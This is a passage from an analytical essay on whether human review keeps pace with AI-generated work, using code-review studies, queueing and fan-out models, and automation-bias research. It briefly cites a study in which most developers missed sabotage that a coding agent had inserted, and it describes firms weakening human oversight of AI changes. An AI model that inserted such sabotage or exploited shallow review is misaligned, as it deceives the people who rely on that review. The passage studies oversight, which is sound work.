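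Checking also happens later and takes more time in total when the author leaves it to others. If a brief has 30 citations and each takes three minutes to look up, its author can check them all in an hour and a half. If the author doesn't, the opposing lawyer and the judge's clerk may each spend that long, and then everyone has to deal with the correction, the hearing and the penalty. A newspaper's readers can't coordinate their checking, so hundreds of them might search for the same nonexistent novel.

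### Errors that are harder to recognise

Outsiders mostly find errors they can recognise without knowing much about the work. Anyone with access to a legal database can discover that a case doesn't exist, but someone has to read a real case and understand the argument to see that the case doesn't support it. Hicks notes that AI's legal mistakes also include arguments that subtly hurt the client, and an opponent who notices one has no reason to mention it.

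Markus Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer whose filing cited real cases but quoted sentences that weren't in them. When the lawyer learned of the problem, he submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of what the cases said. He chaired the AI subcommittee at his firm, which had an AI policy and had trained over 200 people. He had to pay $2,500 himself, and the firm was not sanctioned. If he had originally left out the quotation marks, there would have been no quoted words to search for, and the court might never have noticed the errors.

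The decline in Charlotin's quarterly counts could therefore mean that filings contain fewer errors or that courts catch a smaller share of them. If courts caught half of all invented cases but only 5% of false descriptions of real ones, a hundred filings with invented cases would lead to 50 decisions, and a hundred with false descriptions would lead to 5. If better models replaced every invented case with a false description of a real one, the public count would fall by 90% with no change in the number of misleading filings.

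## Waiting time and workload in human review

Premise 4 is that one person cannot give enough time and attention to checking the larger volume of work. Time is easier to measure than attention because software teams record when an author submits a change and when someone approves it. Almost all of these records come from firms with several reviewers, so they mostly show how groups cope with more AI-assisted work.

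### Why a little more work can mean a much longer wait

The slowest step in a process, or bottleneck, limits how much the whole process can finish, so speeding up the other steps adds little. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) estimates that writing and testing code takes up roughly 25–35% of software development. If the share is 30% and AI makes that part instantaneous, the other 70% remains, so the same people can finish at most about 1.4 times as much.

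Work also piles up in front of a bottleneck. Suppose reviewers can finish μ items a day and authors submit λ items a day. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from submission to approval, in days, is

1/(μ − λ)

If reviewers can handle 10 items a day and 8 arrive, authors wait half a day on average. If AI raises arrivals by 20%, to 9.6 a day, reviewers have only 20% more work, but the average wait grows fivefold, to two and a half days. The average number of unfinished items grows from 4 to 24. If 12 items arrive each day, the backlog grows by two items a day until arrivals fall or capacity rises, so there is no stable average wait.

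Items wait even when reviewers have spare capacity overall, because work arrives unevenly. A reviewer with nothing to do on Monday morning can't save that time for Thursday afternoon. As arrivals approach capacity, reviewers have fewer quiet periods to clear the backlog.

The formula assumes that items arrive at random times, that one reviewer (or a team working as one) takes them in order, and that review times vary randomly around a fixed average. It also assumes that nobody withdraws an item and that the averages stay the same long enough for the queue to settle. Real queues depart from these assumptions. Agents that all finish overnight lengthen the wait by creating a burst of work, and authors who see a long queue may shorten it by holding back their next change.

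The formula also assumes that each item needs only one review, which is unrealistic if AI produces poor drafts. Suppose reviewers send back a share r of everything they see, and a second look takes as long as the first. The average time in the queue is then 1/(μ(1 − r) − λ). With 8 new items a day and 7.5% sent back, the average is 0.8 days. If the share sent back doubles to 15%, the average rises to 2 days, even though authors submit no more new work.

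Reviewers can raise their capacity by reading less carefully. If they halve the time they spend on each item, capacity doubles to 20 items a day, and the wait with 9.6 items arriving a day falls from two and a half days to about a tenth of a day. A short queue can therefore mean that reviewers have plenty of time or that they are skimming.

### More code but little more finished work

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026) measured what happens to review when firms adopt AI. The August 2026 version covers 718 firms, about 700,000 workers and 300 million work events from January 2021 to March 2026. The data come from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. They combine GitHub activity, calendars, records of AI use, and tasks in Jira, a program for assigning and tracking work.

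Chen and Stratton used difference-in-differences, as did the study of projects that adopted Cursor. They compared firms that adopted AI with firms that adopted it later or not at all. This works if the firms would have followed similar paths without AI. They find that plausible because the date of adoption depends partly on how long a firm's security checks, legal approval and trials take, which may have little to do with how fast the firm is growing. But a firm that gets through those steps quickly may also be better run in other ways.

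In the August version, AI assistants, which suggest code while a programmer works, had small effects, while agents increased lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. But the number of Jira issues firms resolved, which happens once the code is in use, rose only slightly. The increase wasn't significant, and the estimates for agents rule out one of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton also used machine learning to predict how long each issue would take an engineer. The predicted length didn't change, so firms probably weren't completing bigger tasks instead of more of them.

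They attribute the gap to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and included more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revisions. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article about the study, reports that requested changes per pull request nearly doubled while pull request size stayed flat. If that is accurate, worse drafts probably added to the delay caused by higher volume.

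The article also describes a junior engineer on a project where only one person, a senior engineer, could approve changes. The senior engineer could review the junior's work about once a week, so a change sent back twice would take about three weeks to be approved, even if each review lasted ten minutes.

These delays appeared while firms still had their reviewers. In the August version, adopting AI agents had no significant effect on employment, and the estimates rule out a fall in total staff of more than 2.9%. The estimate for engineers is less precise and rules out only a fall of more than 13.8%.

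Chen and Stratton released a new version with more recent data on 14 November. Woodruff (2026) reports in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* that it covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms up to August 2026. In this version, firms that adopted agents wrote 44% more lines of code and opened 35.7% more pull requests, while resolved issues rose by 13.7%, a borderline result. The time from submission to approval rose by 56.1%, and comments per change rose by 38.6%. Chen and Stratton estimate that review labour increased by 43.4% and coding labour fell by 22.7%.

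### Code that never reaches a release

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) reports an even larger gap in a study that followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. The researchers combined public records with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tools. They compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, because many people who seem not to use AI now may be using it privately.

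The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work on their own.

| What developers produced | Multiple of the level without AI |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Agents that work alongside the programmer account for much of this. These agents alone increased lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%.

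Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which every stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. Suppose AI multiplies the output of one stage by A and human effort at the next stage stays the same. The output of the next stage is then multiplied by

(θA^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter θ measures how much the next stage depends on the previous one. If θ is 0.5, a 1% increase in code raises the next stage's output by about 0.5%. The other parameter, ρ, reflects how easily more code can make up for a lack of human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. An elasticity of 0 would mean that more code can't make up for missing human effort at all. If θ is 0.5 (an invented value), doubling the code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and an infinite amount of code raises it by only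 26%.

Review can explain only part of the pattern in the table, though. The biggest drop, from lines of code to files changed, happens before anyone opens a pull request, and may occur simply because AI writes longer code. The number of releases is also a rough measure of output, since a team that releases once a month can put twice as many changes into each release. A commentary also titled *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) questions whether software moves along a production line at all, since a single commit often changes fifty files.

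Some of the missing software may not have been released yet. Quartz (2026) notes that code can take weeks or months to be released and that autonomous agents became widely available only in mid-2025. It also notes that the study excludes companies' internal software. Other steps can also cause delays. O'Reilly reports that Fiona Fung, an engineering director for Claude Code at Anthropic, named verification, code review and security as her team's new bottlenecks, and singled out the systems that build and test code automatically.

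Demirer and colleagues expect AI to relieve some human bottlenecks as it improves, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*. Current models are much better than those of 2025, so a given change may already need less review.

A more important limitation for premise 4 is that the model treats AI output as useless until a person has reviewed it. People can release code that nobody has read, as Steinberger does. Review then no longer limits their output, but errors that a reader would have caught can reach users. The model can help explain why software comes out slowly, but it can't predict how many of these errors there will be.

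### How firms deal with the backlog

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the amount of code per change rose by 105.9% in a year and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. Agents accounted for over 80% of the growth in the number of changes. If these averages can be combined, each developer now produces about 3.1 times as much code for someone to read. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and in some large groups thousands of changes were waiting for review.

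Meta responded by letting an automated system approve changes it classifies as low-risk. The system has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Developers reverted these changes a third as often as others, and the changes caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. The system selects the safest changes, though, so they would probably have caused few incidents whoever reviewed them.

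*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of another company that let many changes bypass human reviewers. Hao He also led the Cursor study. The data cover 196,212 pull requests at the company, a mid-sized software firm, between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

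By April 2026 the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an automated AI system rose from about 19% to 84%. If 89% is a fair baseline for early 2025, roughly nine times as many pull requests went without human review as in that period.

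The share of pull requests with a written human comment also fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved about twice as many without comment as before.

The overall delay in completing changes fell in early 2026 because more changes were completed without a person commenting on them. At the peak, the slowest tenth of all changes took about 66 hours or more from first commit to completion. For changes that a person had commented on, the equivalent figure was about 63 hours before the growth in volume, peaked at about 114, and was still around 73 in 2026. A manager who watched only the overall delay could have concluded that reviewers had caught up.

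Even so, He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of changes than before. After merging an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than to open a new feature. These crude measures miss many defects and all incidents. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and a public target based on merged pull requests, so its response may not be typical.

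### What reviewers say about their time

*Level Up!*, by Newman, Bird and colleagues, reports a summer 2026 survey of reviewers at a large software company. Since AI-assisted programming began, 56% had found it harder to keep up with the volume and pace of reviews, and 22% had found it easier. Of the respondents, 41% felt pressure to review faster at least half the time, and 35% reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted at least that often. Such reviews had become more common since before AI according to 47%, and less common according to 19%.

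One interviewee said of code authors, "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Another described an AI-written fix for a fault in an email program that would have stopped people from viewing their mail properly almost all of the time, which the team realised only after someone had merged the change. Errors like this are hard for a hurried reviewer to catch because the code appears to do what its author asked for.

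The median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on reviews, much more than most developers seem to want. In earlier research, DX found that developers would ideally spend about 7% of their time reviewing code, or just under three hours of a 40-hour week.

People who used AI to review code reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, perhaps because people with long review queues are more likely to try AI. One interviewee built a review agent after realising that reviews could fill an eight-hour day. Yet 78% of respondents said that AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% said that it had made them faster.

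These answers can both be true if work grows faster than AI saves time. In the queue model, suppose AI raises a reviewer's capacity from 10 to 13 items a day while arrivals rise from 8 to 12. The reviewer works 30% faster, but the average time to approval doubles from half a day to a full day.

About 9% of the people who received the survey answered it. Those under the most pressure may have been keen to complain or too busy to reply, so the percentages could be too high or too low. The percentages also reflect how people feel about their reviews, and someone who worries about being less thorough may still catch as many errors as before.

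### Is slow review failing or working?

One reading of this evidence is that review is failing because reviewers have more code than they can read, so they approve some of it without comment and leave some of it to machines. The company that He and colleagues studied fits this reading, as do the reviewers who told Newman and colleagues that they were less thorough than they wanted to be.

Slower review can also be read as a sign that the safeguard is working. Woodruff had written that most teams using AI turn review into a rubber stamp, but he changed his mind after reading Chen and Stratton's November version, in which reviewers wrote more comments and took longer to approve changes, while bug reports per developer didn't change significantly. He thinks agents submit more code of lower quality, and reviewers catch the errors and send it back. If he is right, review takes longer because reviewers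 are keeping those errors from reaching users.

The increase in requested revisions in the August version is good evidence for Woodruff's view, since a reviewer who approves everything doesn't ask for changes. The longer time to approval is weaker evidence because a change can wait for days before anyone reads it. In the November version, review labour rose by 43.4% and pull requests by 35.7%, which implies about 6% more labour per pull request. If that estimate is right, most of the 56.1% increase in approval time probably came from waiting, as in the queue model, not closer reading.

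The steady number of bug reports is encouraging, but it includes only bugs that somebody noticed and reported. The result also conflicts with Faros's finding that AI use was associated with 54% more bugs per developer. Chen and Stratton's comparison of firms before and after adoption is better suited to isolating the effect of AI, and unlike Faros, they don't sell a product that addresses the problem. But Woodruff suspects that firms that pay to analyse their engineering are more disciplined than most.

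Within one company, some pull requests can receive more human comments while many others receive none. He et al. compared AI-authored pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, after accounting for size. The AI-authored ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to completion. Over the same period, the share of all pull requests that received any human comment fell.

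Reviews can also slow down because a company tightens them after errors get through. Woodruff reports that an engineer interviewed by Chen and Stratton said AI-generated commits had caused outages at their company, and that the company then required a senior engineer to approve all AI-generated code. That rule would have slowed reviews even if the amount of code had not increased. This is one account from 21 interviews, so it doesn't show how common such rules are.

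Neither Chen and Stratton's November version nor He and colleagues' study includes data on outages. A count of outages alone wouldn't show whether review had become less effective, because it also depends on the quality of the incoming code. Suppose that before AI, authors submit 100 serious errors a year and reviewers catch 60, so 40 cause outages. With AI, authors submit 200 and reviewers catch 120, so 80 cause outages. Outages double even though reviewers still catch 60% of the errors. If reviewers caught only 80 of the 200, outages would triple to 120, and review would be less effective because the share of errors caught would have fallen to 40%.

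Researchers would need to count the serious errors that reviewers caught and those that later caused outages to tell these cases apart. They would also need to know who approved each change, whether that person left comments, and how many other changes were waiting for them. If review is failing under load, reviewers should catch a smaller share of errors when their queues are long. If it is working, that share should stay about the same while changes wait longer for review.

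Busy periods may also involve riskier work, such as in the week before a launch, so it would help to look at times when a reviewer's queue grew for an unrelated reason, such as a colleague's holiday. Researchers should also weight outages by severity, since a day without payments matters more than ten brief faults. Meta already links production incidents to individual changes, so it may have much of the data for such a study.

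There is therefore good evidence that many reviewers are short of time, but little evidence on whether more errors escape as a result. Even if review is holding up now, firms have a strong incentive to weaken it. In a simulation in the November version, if review stays at its current pace, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as quickly as coding, it rises by 341.4%. Woodruff worries that managers will respond by approving more changes automatically, which would shorten the delay whether or not anyone understood the changes. Organisations can also shorten queues without giving up scrutiny, for example by asking for smaller changes.

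### People who don't need anyone's approval

These results may have little bearing on someone who works alone. In a firm that requires approval, changes have to wait when reviewers are overloaded. A solo operator who is short of time can instead merge code without reading it, which may let errors through.

Teams can also ask colleagues for review. In Chen and Stratton's November version, the reviewer already knew the code in 82.8% of reviews. A solo operator usually has no such colleague. Osmani (2026), in *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, writes that solo developers rely on automation to keep up with AI, while teams use review to build shared context and ownership.

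The queue model also fits solo operators poorly, because the same person controls the pace of both incoming work and review. A careful operator can stop giving agents new tasks whenever unread changes pile up. This keeps the backlog small, but the agents produce less than they could have.

Suppose an operator spends 10 minutes directing an agent on each change and 20 minutes reading the result. They can complete 16 changes in an eight-hour day. If they stop reading, they can complete 48, assuming they can keep track of that many tasks. Approval times would then look excellent because every change would be accepted immediately. A firm that tripled its output without adding reviewers would usually see a backlog or a growing number of unapproved changes, but the solo operator's records might show only that work had become three times faster.

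## How many AI agents one person can supervise

An operator who works alone divides the day between directing agents, answering their questions and reading what they produce. About twenty years ago, robotics researchers studied the similar problem of how many robots one person could operate at once, a number they called fan-out.

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate fan-out from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after its operator stops paying attention to it. Interaction time is how much attention the operator must then give it before it can carry on. Fan-out is

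(neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

or neglect time divided by interaction time, plus one. If an AI agent works unattended for 30 minutes and then needs 6 minutes of attention, one person can run six agents. While the operator deals with one, the other five keep working. If the operator also reviews the work properly, and this brings the attention per run to 15 minutes, the number falls to three.

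Rearranging the formula shows that an operator can keep all the agents busy only if the time spent on each run is no more than the neglect time divided by one less than the number of agents. If each of Steinberger's five to ten agents worked unattended for an hour, he would have 15 minutes per run with five agents and less than 7 minutes with ten. In that time he would have to plan the next task and do any checking.

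### Longer runs leave more to review

Agents that work for longer on their own may not solve this problem. Olsen and Goodrich warn that a longer neglect time doesn't always reduce the demand on attention, because it can also lengthen the interaction. Their example is a robot that takes instructions in formal logic. It might run for a long time by itself, but writing the instructions could take so long that its operator would be worse off. A long run by a coding agent may also need a more detailed specification, and it usually leaves more code to read.

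| Agent works unattended | Attention per run | Agents one person can run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 minutes | 6 minutes | 6 |
| 30 minutes | 15 minutes | 3 |
| 120 minutes | 60 minutes | 3 |
| 120 minutes | 30 minutes | 5 |

In the third row, the agent works four times as long as in the second and needs four times as much attention, so fan-out stays at three. Fan-out rises only if attention grows more slowly than the agent's working time, as in the last row.

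Once the operator is fully busy, they can't check any more work, so running more agents only adds unread results.

Reading every line would take far more attention than any of these examples allow. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that agents write 140–200 lines of meaningful code a minute, while a focused person reads 20–40. At those speeds, a person needs 3.5 to 10 minutes to read what an agent writes in one minute, so fan-out is only 1.1 to 1.3, and even a single agent would be idle most of the time. In practice the ratio is less extreme, because agents also spend time running tests and rewriting their own code, and the finished change can be much shorter than everything they wrote to produce it.

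### Simulated robots and drones

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, tested the idea with simulated robots that searched a maze for targets. In one competition, eight people each ran eight races with 18 robots available, which was more than they could use. On average, they kept 1.5 robots active when the robots stopped at obstacles, 2.9 when the robots bounced off, and 5.1 when the robots planned a way around. With fewer obstacles in the maze, the average for the planning robots rose to 9.1. More capable machines and easier tasks both raised fan-out, even with the same controls.

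A robot counted as active while it was moving, and it completed its task by touching a target, so nobody had to check whether it had done the job correctly. A coding agent can be active in this sense for half an hour while it solves the wrong problem. Fan-out therefore measures how many agents a person can keep busy, which is only an upper limit on how many that person can check. The number they can check is well below that limit if interaction time covers only giving instructions and answering questions.

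Interaction time probably grows with the number of machines, although the simple formula treats it as fixed. Olsen and Wood suggest that it includes choosing which robot needs help, remembering what that robot was doing, solving its problem and giving it a command. When they made the bouncing robots faster, so that each could be left alone for less time, people kept fewer of them active (1.6 instead of 4.4), and the calculated effort per robot fell by more than a quarter. They attribute the drop in effort to less monitoring and less switching between robots. If switching adds 5 minutes to a 15-minute review of an agent's work, fan-out falls from 3 to 2.5.

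Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time to the formula:

neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A drone that needs help may have to wait because its operator is busy with another drone, as changes wait for reviewers in a company. It may also wait because the operator has lost track of the situation and doesn't know anything is wrong. If an agent works for 30 minutes, needs 15 minutes of attention and waits an average of 5 minutes for the operator to turn to it, fan-out is again 2.5.

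In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, 12 people each supervised four simulated drones on a military mission. In the busier session, counting the time drones spent waiting for the operator lowered the predicted number of drones one person could control by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. Problems the operator hadn't noticed accounted for 72% of the waiting time in that session and 63% in the quieter one.

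More help from the software did not always make supervision easier. One version predicted busy periods and recommended schedule changes, but operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Another version armed and fired the drones' weapons automatically unless the operator objected within 30 seconds, and the predicted number of drones one person could supervise still fell by 36%. Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages aren't reliable. Every operator supervised four drones, so the experiment can't show how performance changes as the number grows.

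In one experiment, 42 US Navy personnel redirected 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight while doing other tasks. With 16 missiles, they did significantly worse on three measures of performance and were less aware of the situation.

People also seem to need some idle time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. The fan-out formula assumes they are busy all the time. Keeping operators busy only 70% of the time would reduce a limit of six agents to about four, and a limit of three to about two. A simulation by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo likewise suggests that operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity.

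These results don't transfer directly to software, because a neglected drone can fly into a threat, while a coding agent that has finished its task can usually wait until morning. The more serious risk with coding agents is that one will make a wrong assumption and keep building on it for an hour because nobody noticed.

### How many agents people run

Most people who use coding agents run only one or two at a time. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) examined how people used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, during one week in June 2026. About two thirds of users outside OpenAI never had two agents working at the same time, and most of the others never had more than two. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* reports that users of Claude Code also mostly run one or two.

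One reason may be that most runs are too short. In Claude Code, the agent typically works for about 45 seconds before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). If each stop needs a minute of attention, fan-out is 1.75. But the longest 0.1% of runs lasted at least 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes three months earlier.

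In the same week in June, 28.6% of OpenAI's own staff who used Codex had five or more agents working at once at some point. Johnston and colleagues describe this as managing and reviewing the work of a team of agents, but their data show only that the agents were running.

The figures for total running time suggest that the heaviest users can't review everything closely. The median OpenAI employee using Codex had agents working for 2.5 hours on 11 June. At 15 minutes of attention per 30 minutes of agent work, that would take a manageable hour and a quarter. But employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work in an average day, which would take more than 35 hours of attention at the same ratio. If they spent eight hours a day only on review, they would have less than 7 minutes for each hour of agent work. Some of those runs may have needed little review, for example if an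 agent spent hours on an experiment and returned a single number.

The tasks are also getting larger. Johnston and colleagues estimate that the share of individual Codex users who requested at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Both the number of agents and the length of their runs may have grown since then.

### What it is like to supervise several agents

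Long and colleagues interviewed 14 researchers, engineers and managers at Microsoft who often ran coding agents in parallel. Running three sessions at once was most common. Most had never run more than five on their own computers, although one had sent small, separate tasks to 20 agents in the cloud.

All 14 said that coordinating and monitoring the agents took effort. They missed questions from agents, found sessions that had been stuck for some time, and forgot what they had asked for. One said that their brain got "fried quickly" when they ran several sessions. Another read the agents' notes to remember where each session stood, and said, "I'm not looking at code." Such notes make it faster to switch between sessions, but they can contain the agent's misunderstandings, as can the tests it writes.

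In *Your parallel Agent limit*, Osmani thinks most of the burden of switching between agents is the time it takes to recover afterwards. He argues that an operator with four agents never fully recovers before the next switch. He bases this on general research about task switching and on his own experience, not on a measurement of people supervising agents.

Long and colleagues then built a tool to make parallel work easier. It plans which tasks can run together, keeps a record of each session, and shows which agents need attention. They tested it by giving 16 people 20 minutes to complete six small programming tasks with the tool and 20 minutes to complete six similar tasks without it.

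With the tool, participants finished an average of 5.7 tasks instead of 4.2, completed 63% more tasks per minute, and ran more agents at their peak (3.3 instead of 2.3). But they didn't feel significantly more in control, or more successful at redirecting the agents. They didn't have to review any code, so the experiment can't show whether they would have caught more errors or fewer with the tool.

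Checking can be shallow even when reviewing is part of the job. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers working with coding agents, in which 94% missed sabotage that an agent had inserted. The most common reason was that they had barely reviewed the code. Sabotage is meant to be hard to find, so people may catch a larger share of ordinary mistakes.

Operators know that checking output limits how many agents they can supervise. Willison (2025), in *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle*, writes that he had doubted the benefit of running several agents because his own reviewing speed was the "natural bottleneck" and he already found it hard to keep up with one. He began running several anyway. In an August 2025 survey of its own staff, Anthropic found that more than half thought they could fully delegate at most 20% of their work. Respondents described working closely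 with the agent and validating its output, especially when the work was complex or high-stakes. An operator who still works this way has little attention left for a fifth or sixth agent.

### Automatic approvals and interruptions

By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve each action, but users can turn these requests off. In data from late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

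This could mean that people supervise agents less as they come to trust them. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between stops), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how people supervise as they gain experience, from approving one step at a time to letting the agent work and stepping in when something needs correcting.

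This is a reasonable interpretation, and the interruptions show that many experienced users still pay some attention. Willison also argues that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make agents safe, so people may lose little by giving up those clicks. Someone could approve every action automatically and still read the finished code carefully.

However, the rise in interruptions is weak evidence that users catch more errors. Anthropic classified a sample of interruptions by reason, and only 32% were to provide missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users have the same mix of reasons, they interrupt to add context or correct something in about 3% of turns. Beginners can also stop a mistake by refusing an action instead of interrupting, so their lower interruption rate doesn't mean they were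 paying less attention.

Other differences between the groups could explain the trends. Anthropic notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that some may be changing default settings that never suited them. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months are unusually heavy users and may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

Fewer interventions can be a good sign. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded, but if its judgments were roughly right, people stepped in less because there was less to correct.

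An operator has to notice a problem before stepping in, and noticing gets harder with more agents. Someone running six agents can watch only one or two closely, and may miss another opening the wrong file, a mistake they might have seen if it were the only agent. The operators in Cummings and Mitchell's study often missed problems when supervising only four drones. To test whether this happens with coding agents, researchers could plant the same errors in the agents' work for people running one agent and people running six, then compare how many each group catches.

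Agents can reduce this burden by asking for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Asking helps when the agent can tell that a request is unclear, but it wouldn't help with a clear request that is mistaken, like the one to close accounts after 30 days.

Supervising several agents may be even harder outside software, where, as Anthropic points out, checking work may require as much expertise as producing it. Suppose an agent drafts a legal brief in 10 minutes and a lawyer needs 90 minutes to look up its citations. Fan-out is then about 1.1, not counting the time the lawyer needs to evaluate the argument.

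## Why reviewers check less over time

The second half of premise 4 is that attention fails even when there is time to review. An operator who runs only one or two agents may read everything they produce and still read it badly. The claim is hard to test because a missed error can have several causes that look alike afterwards.

Suppose a programmer at an online shop has approved 300 changes from an AI agent, nearly all of them good. The next change refunds customers twice if they cancel on the day they ordered, and the programmer approves it. Four explanations are possible.

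| Explanation | How the programmer missed the double refund | Evidence that would point to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automation complacency: insufficient monitoring of an automated system because it usually works | They were busy with another task and barely looked at the change | People miss more when other tasks compete for their attention |
| Automation bias: following an automated system against other available evidence | They saw two refunds in a test log but believed the agent's summary, which mentioned one | People miss errors even on the first item, and miss more if they think a machine made it |
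| Habituation: a decline in scrutiny as similar items come up again and again | They looked at every line but no longer took much of it in | The same person catches a smaller share of similar errors than before |
| Justified trust: checking less because errors have become unlikely | They decided, after 300 changes, that a close reading wasn't worth the time | People check less as errors get rarer, and more when errors get more common or costly |

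The causes can also combine. The programmer may have started checking less for a good reason, then kept doing so out of habit after the agent moved to harder work.

### Monitoring a machine that usually works

The classic experiments on complacency used flight simulators. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes one in which 24 adults kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the aircraft's fuel while an automated system monitored four gauges for faults. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. When the automation missed one, the person had ten seconds to notice it and press a key.

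For half the participants, the automation either always caught 14 of the 16 faults or always caught 9. For the other half, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. From the second ten-minute block onwards, people with constant automation caught significantly fewer of the faults the automation missed than people with alternating automation, who were soon catching more than 80%.

It made no significant difference whether the constant automation caught 14 faults or 9. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted that people who meet an unchanging system would decide early how well it works and then stop questioning that judgment. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, participants used to constant reliability improved but did not catch up with the others.

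*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) found the same difference with 40 people, after about 20 minutes with the automation. In the same study, people whose only task was monitoring detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability was constant. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), likewise concludes that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

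The experiments give premise 4 only limited support. They show that people monitor badly while they are busy with something else, like an operator who instructs four agents while checking the work of a fifth. They don't show that attention fails in someone who has an hour to read a single change. Adding a second person to monitor may not help busy operators, since the two-person crews in Skitka's simulator missed about as many events as people flying alone.

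### Errors that rarely appear

As AI improves, reviewers come across fewer errors, and people are bad at finding things they seldom see. Wolfe and colleagues reported this for visual searches in 2005, and it is now called the low-prevalence effect. When targets are rare, people miss a larger share of them but also raise fewer false alarms. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) suggests that this happens because people need stronger evidence before they report a target and give up searching sooner.

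People can become much worse at spotting items when those items are rare. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players looked for illegal items. Players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

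If reviewers behaved like these players, better AI might barely reduce the number of errors that reach users. Suppose 1% of changes contain a certain kind of error and reviewers catch 92% of those errors. Out of 100,000 changes, 1,000 contain the error and 80 of those reach users. If the AI improves until only 0.1% of changes contain the error, there are 100 errors to catch. If reviewers then catch only 27% of them, 73 reach users, almost as many as before.

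This calculation is only an illustration, because it applies figures from quick visual searches to work that requires reading and reasoning. The figures also describe how often each type of item appeared, so the closest parallel is a reviewer who often finds badly named variables and almost never finds a security flaw. The 1992 simulator experiment doesn't show the same pattern, since people who had to catch two faults every ten minutes did about as well as those who had to catch seven.

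Some of these misses are also easy to prevent. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people who seldom saw a target answered too quickly and often knew immediately that they had made a mistake. They caught many of these misses when they were allowed to correct their last answer. The same option should help a reviewer who notices a problem a second after clicking "approve", but not one who missed an error about refunds because they never understood how refunds work.

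### Teachers who saw one wrong grade

Automation bias doesn't depend on repetition, so a single judgement can reveal it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 teachers in Greece one piece of student work each, with a grade of 5 out of 10. They randomly told teachers that the grade came from a colleague or from an algorithm. The grade was always wrong, either too harsh (the student had four of five answers right and deserved 8) or too lenient (the student had one right and deserved 2). Each piece of work came with a list marking the answers as correct or incorrect, so teachers could work out the right grade without knowing the subject well.

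The teachers then gave their own grades. In the harsh version, their grades were on average 1.39 points away from the correct grade if they thought a colleague had given the 5, and 1.59 points if they thought an algorithm had. In the lenient version, the label made no significant difference.

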